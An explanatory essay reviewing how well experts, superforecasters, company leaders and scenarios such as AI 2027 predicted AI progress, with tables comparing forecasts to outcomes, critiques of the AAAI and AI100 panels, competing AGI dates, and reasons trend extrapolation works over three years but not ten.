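Todd's October 2026 review instead covers numerical forecasts with specific dates. Many of them come from LEAP, a panel that has surveyed AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters since June 2025. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

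The table also includes two older forecasts about mathematics and one from *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The forecast for the International Mathematical Olympiad comes from an earlier study by the institute behind LEAP, reported in Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*.

| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
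|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
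| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Largest AI company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |
| Gold medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2030 (experts in 2022) | 2025 |
| Solution to a problem like the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024) | 2026 |

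Todd's forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were higher than most people's, so the typical forecaster missed by even more. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd thinks a good rule would have been to expect anything they promised within six months to take six to 18 months.

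Todd traces his errors to two mistakes. One was that he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, because in early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. Epoch AI estimated the speed-up at 90%, so if the old pace was 1, the new pace was 1.9 and a halfway guess was 1.45, about a quarter too slow.

His other mistake was to think of benchmark scores in percentage points. Suppose a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months. Adding two points every six months gives a forecast of 10% a year and a half later, while continued doubling gives 32%. The doubling has to stop well before 100%, but it is usually the better guess when scores are low.

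The review probably slightly understates forecasters' accuracy. In October 2026, a forecast for the end of the year could already have proved too low, but not yet too high. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for leading companies' revenue, for example, looked too high, but the year wasn't over. The misses also aren't independent, because one unexpectedly fast trend can make every forecast that depends on it wrong. Most forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP and employment so far.

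People haven't always erred in this direction. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, which found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters were biased towards predicting faster progress.

*AI 2027* predicted faster progress overall than has occurred, although its revenue figure was too low. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress on their quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this to about 75% in July 2026 as more data came in. Todd puts the pace at 70–90% and considers the scenario one of the more accurate forecasts.

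In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of that pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, it would start around August 2027, 28 months after publication instead of 21, and finish around the end of 2028. Not counting any help that AI gives to the research, Lifland and Kokotajlo expect slower growth in compute and staff to delay this.

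### Two panels that doubt scaling

The most quoted evidence that researchers doubt scaling is a survey the AAAI published in March 2025. In it, 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any cognitive task as well as a skilled person.

The survey had 475 respondents. About 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about 20% were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, and about 55% took the questions on reasoning, 31% those on robots and other embodied AI, and 36% those in the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If the AGI questions drew a similar share, about 150 to 260 people answered them, and the 76% represents roughly 110 to 200 people. This is enough to show that doubt was common among those who answered, but respondents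 who skipped the questions may hold different views.

AAAI carried out the study between summer 2024 and spring 2025, just as the first reasoning models were coming out, so a respondent could reasonably have taken "current approaches" to mean larger pretraining runs and counted reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers as something new. Someone who expects AGI from today's methods plus one or two additions could also have answered "unlikely". For example, DeepMind's Demis Hassabis has said that another breakthrough or two may be necessary, so he might have been among the 76%.

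The survey also asked about symbolic techniques, and 62% of those who answered thought that human-level reasoning would require them for at least half of the system. Four months after publication, models reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by writing proofs in plain English. That result is hard to reconcile with the majority view, although the question didn't define half of a system and an olympiad covers only one kind of reasoning.

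The AAAI panel also listed abilities that AI systems lacked at the time, including long-term planning, continual learning, human-like memory of past events and causal reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Planning has since improved a great deal, and agents now complete far longer tasks, but continual learning is still an open problem.

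The AI100 panel, which assesses the field for Stanford every five years, published its third report on 10 November 2026. It credits scaling with the main advances in generative AI since 2021, but finds that scaling is running into limits on data and compute, which shifts the frontier towards reasoning and compute at the time of use (Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*). The panel expects better algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason to matter most in the next phase (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*).

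The panel is well placed to judge the field, but it is small and its view isn't wholly independent of the AAAI's. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, who chaired the 12-member panel, had also sat on the AAAI panel, and Peter Norvig, another member, had contributed to the AAAI's chapter on AGI. The panel also warned that its report "will be out of date by the time you read it." Twelve days later OpenAI published a loss curve that showed its pretraining improving several times faster than before. The panel couldn't have used this curve, which is the best evidence on pretraining at the frontier. The curve doesn't refute the concern about data, though, since published training sets have stopped growing.

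The panel admits that few people predicted where AI would be today, and it expects the next five years to be just as surprising if the pace holds. In a talk listed as Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), Wooldridge reviewed the 2021 panel's predictions and asked why insiders had underestimated how far scaling the transformer would go. The successor panel's forecast deserves the same caution.

### Dates for AGI

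Forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by more than 20 years, partly because people mean different things by it.

| Who | When they said it | What they expect | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP panel | April–May 2026 | AI that beats the top 10% of specialists at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost | 2050 (median) |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | AI that can take over an AI company's coding | Around 2028 |
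| *State of AI Report 2026* | October 2026 | AGI, with no definition | 2027 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | October 2026 | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | Before 2028 (65% chance) |

The first three rows come from *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article in which Lee (2026) asks how anyone will grade the prediction of AGI in 2027 without a definition of AGI. The *State of AI Report*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, does grade its own forecasts. Of its ten for the previous year, it rated two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

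The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026) reported Hassabis's estimate, and Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026) reported Legg's. Legg uses "Minimal AGI" to mean an agent that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. That is a much lower standard than beating the top tenth of specialists in nearly every desk job, so Legg and a LEAP panellist could give very different dates even if they agreed about what AI will be able to do in 2028.

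LEAP's panellists also answered before most of the year's mathematical results. LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that they had already raised their expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months. Their median forecast may move again, since AI has progressed faster than many of their shorter-term forecasts. But a forecast about 90% of non-physical work depends on costs and on tasks that are hard to check, where progress has been slower than on benchmarks.

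Everyone in this debate has something at stake. Hassabis and Legg co-founded the same company, which competes for staff and money on the promise of AGI, and Benaich's firm invests in AI. Most academics can't afford a large training run, so they would have less to do if scale were enough. The AAAI study adds that researchers learned to avoid speculating about the future after several "winters", periods when AI lost support because researchers had promised too much. That habit would have protected them in 1990 but served them badly in 2024. These motives don't show that anyone is wrong. Company leaders have a commercial reason to exaggerate, yet their predictions have been closer than most over the past 18 months.

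### Why trends work for three years but not for ten

Much of what will determine AI progress over the next one to three years already exists. Companies have ordered the chips and started building the data centres, and the next important training method has often already appeared in a small experiment. Once scores on a benchmark have begun to rise, continuing the same approach usually raises them further. Most of the forecasters in Todd's review would have done better by extending the recent trend.

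A small error in the trend also does limited harm to a short-term forecast. In March 2025 METR estimated that its time horizon, then about an hour, was doubling every seven months. At that rate it would have reached about seven hours by November 2026, a quarter of the 27 hours that METR later reported on a harder set of tasks. The forecast would have been far too low, but it would have had the right direction and given a rough idea of the kind of work to expect.

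The same disagreement makes a ten-year forecast useless. If task length starts at one hour and doubles every seven months, it reaches about 145,000 hours, or some 70 years of full-time work. Doubling every 3.6 months, METR's newer estimate, gives a result about 75,000 times larger, which has no practical meaning. The trend must slow before then, but the data so far can't show when.

Forecasts that extend past trends also miss new methods. A forecaster in December 2016 would have had good reason to expect further progress in game-playing, because AlphaGo had beaten one of the world's best Go players that March, but that trend wouldn't have predicted the transformer, which appeared six months later. Epoch AI admits that reasoning models show the same difficulty. Researchers had expected models to make better use of compute at answer time, but they couldn't have known from existing results how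 much reinforcement learning would help.

Investment could also stop. Epoch AI considers a change in investors' mood, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or power the most credible reasons for a slowdown, and says that automating AI research could make progress faster than the trend. Spending can grow smoothly for years and then fall within months if lenders withdraw, and the earlier growth would not help predict when.

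A few long forecasts have nevertheless done well. In *Q&A with Shane Legg on risks from AI*, a 2011 interview, Legg gave human-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. His estimate has hardly changed since. But many people have published dates, so some were bound to look good by now, and his 2028 date hasn't arrived yet. He also didn't say what method would get there, and AlexNet, the network that persuaded most researchers to take deep learning seriously, came a year after the interview.
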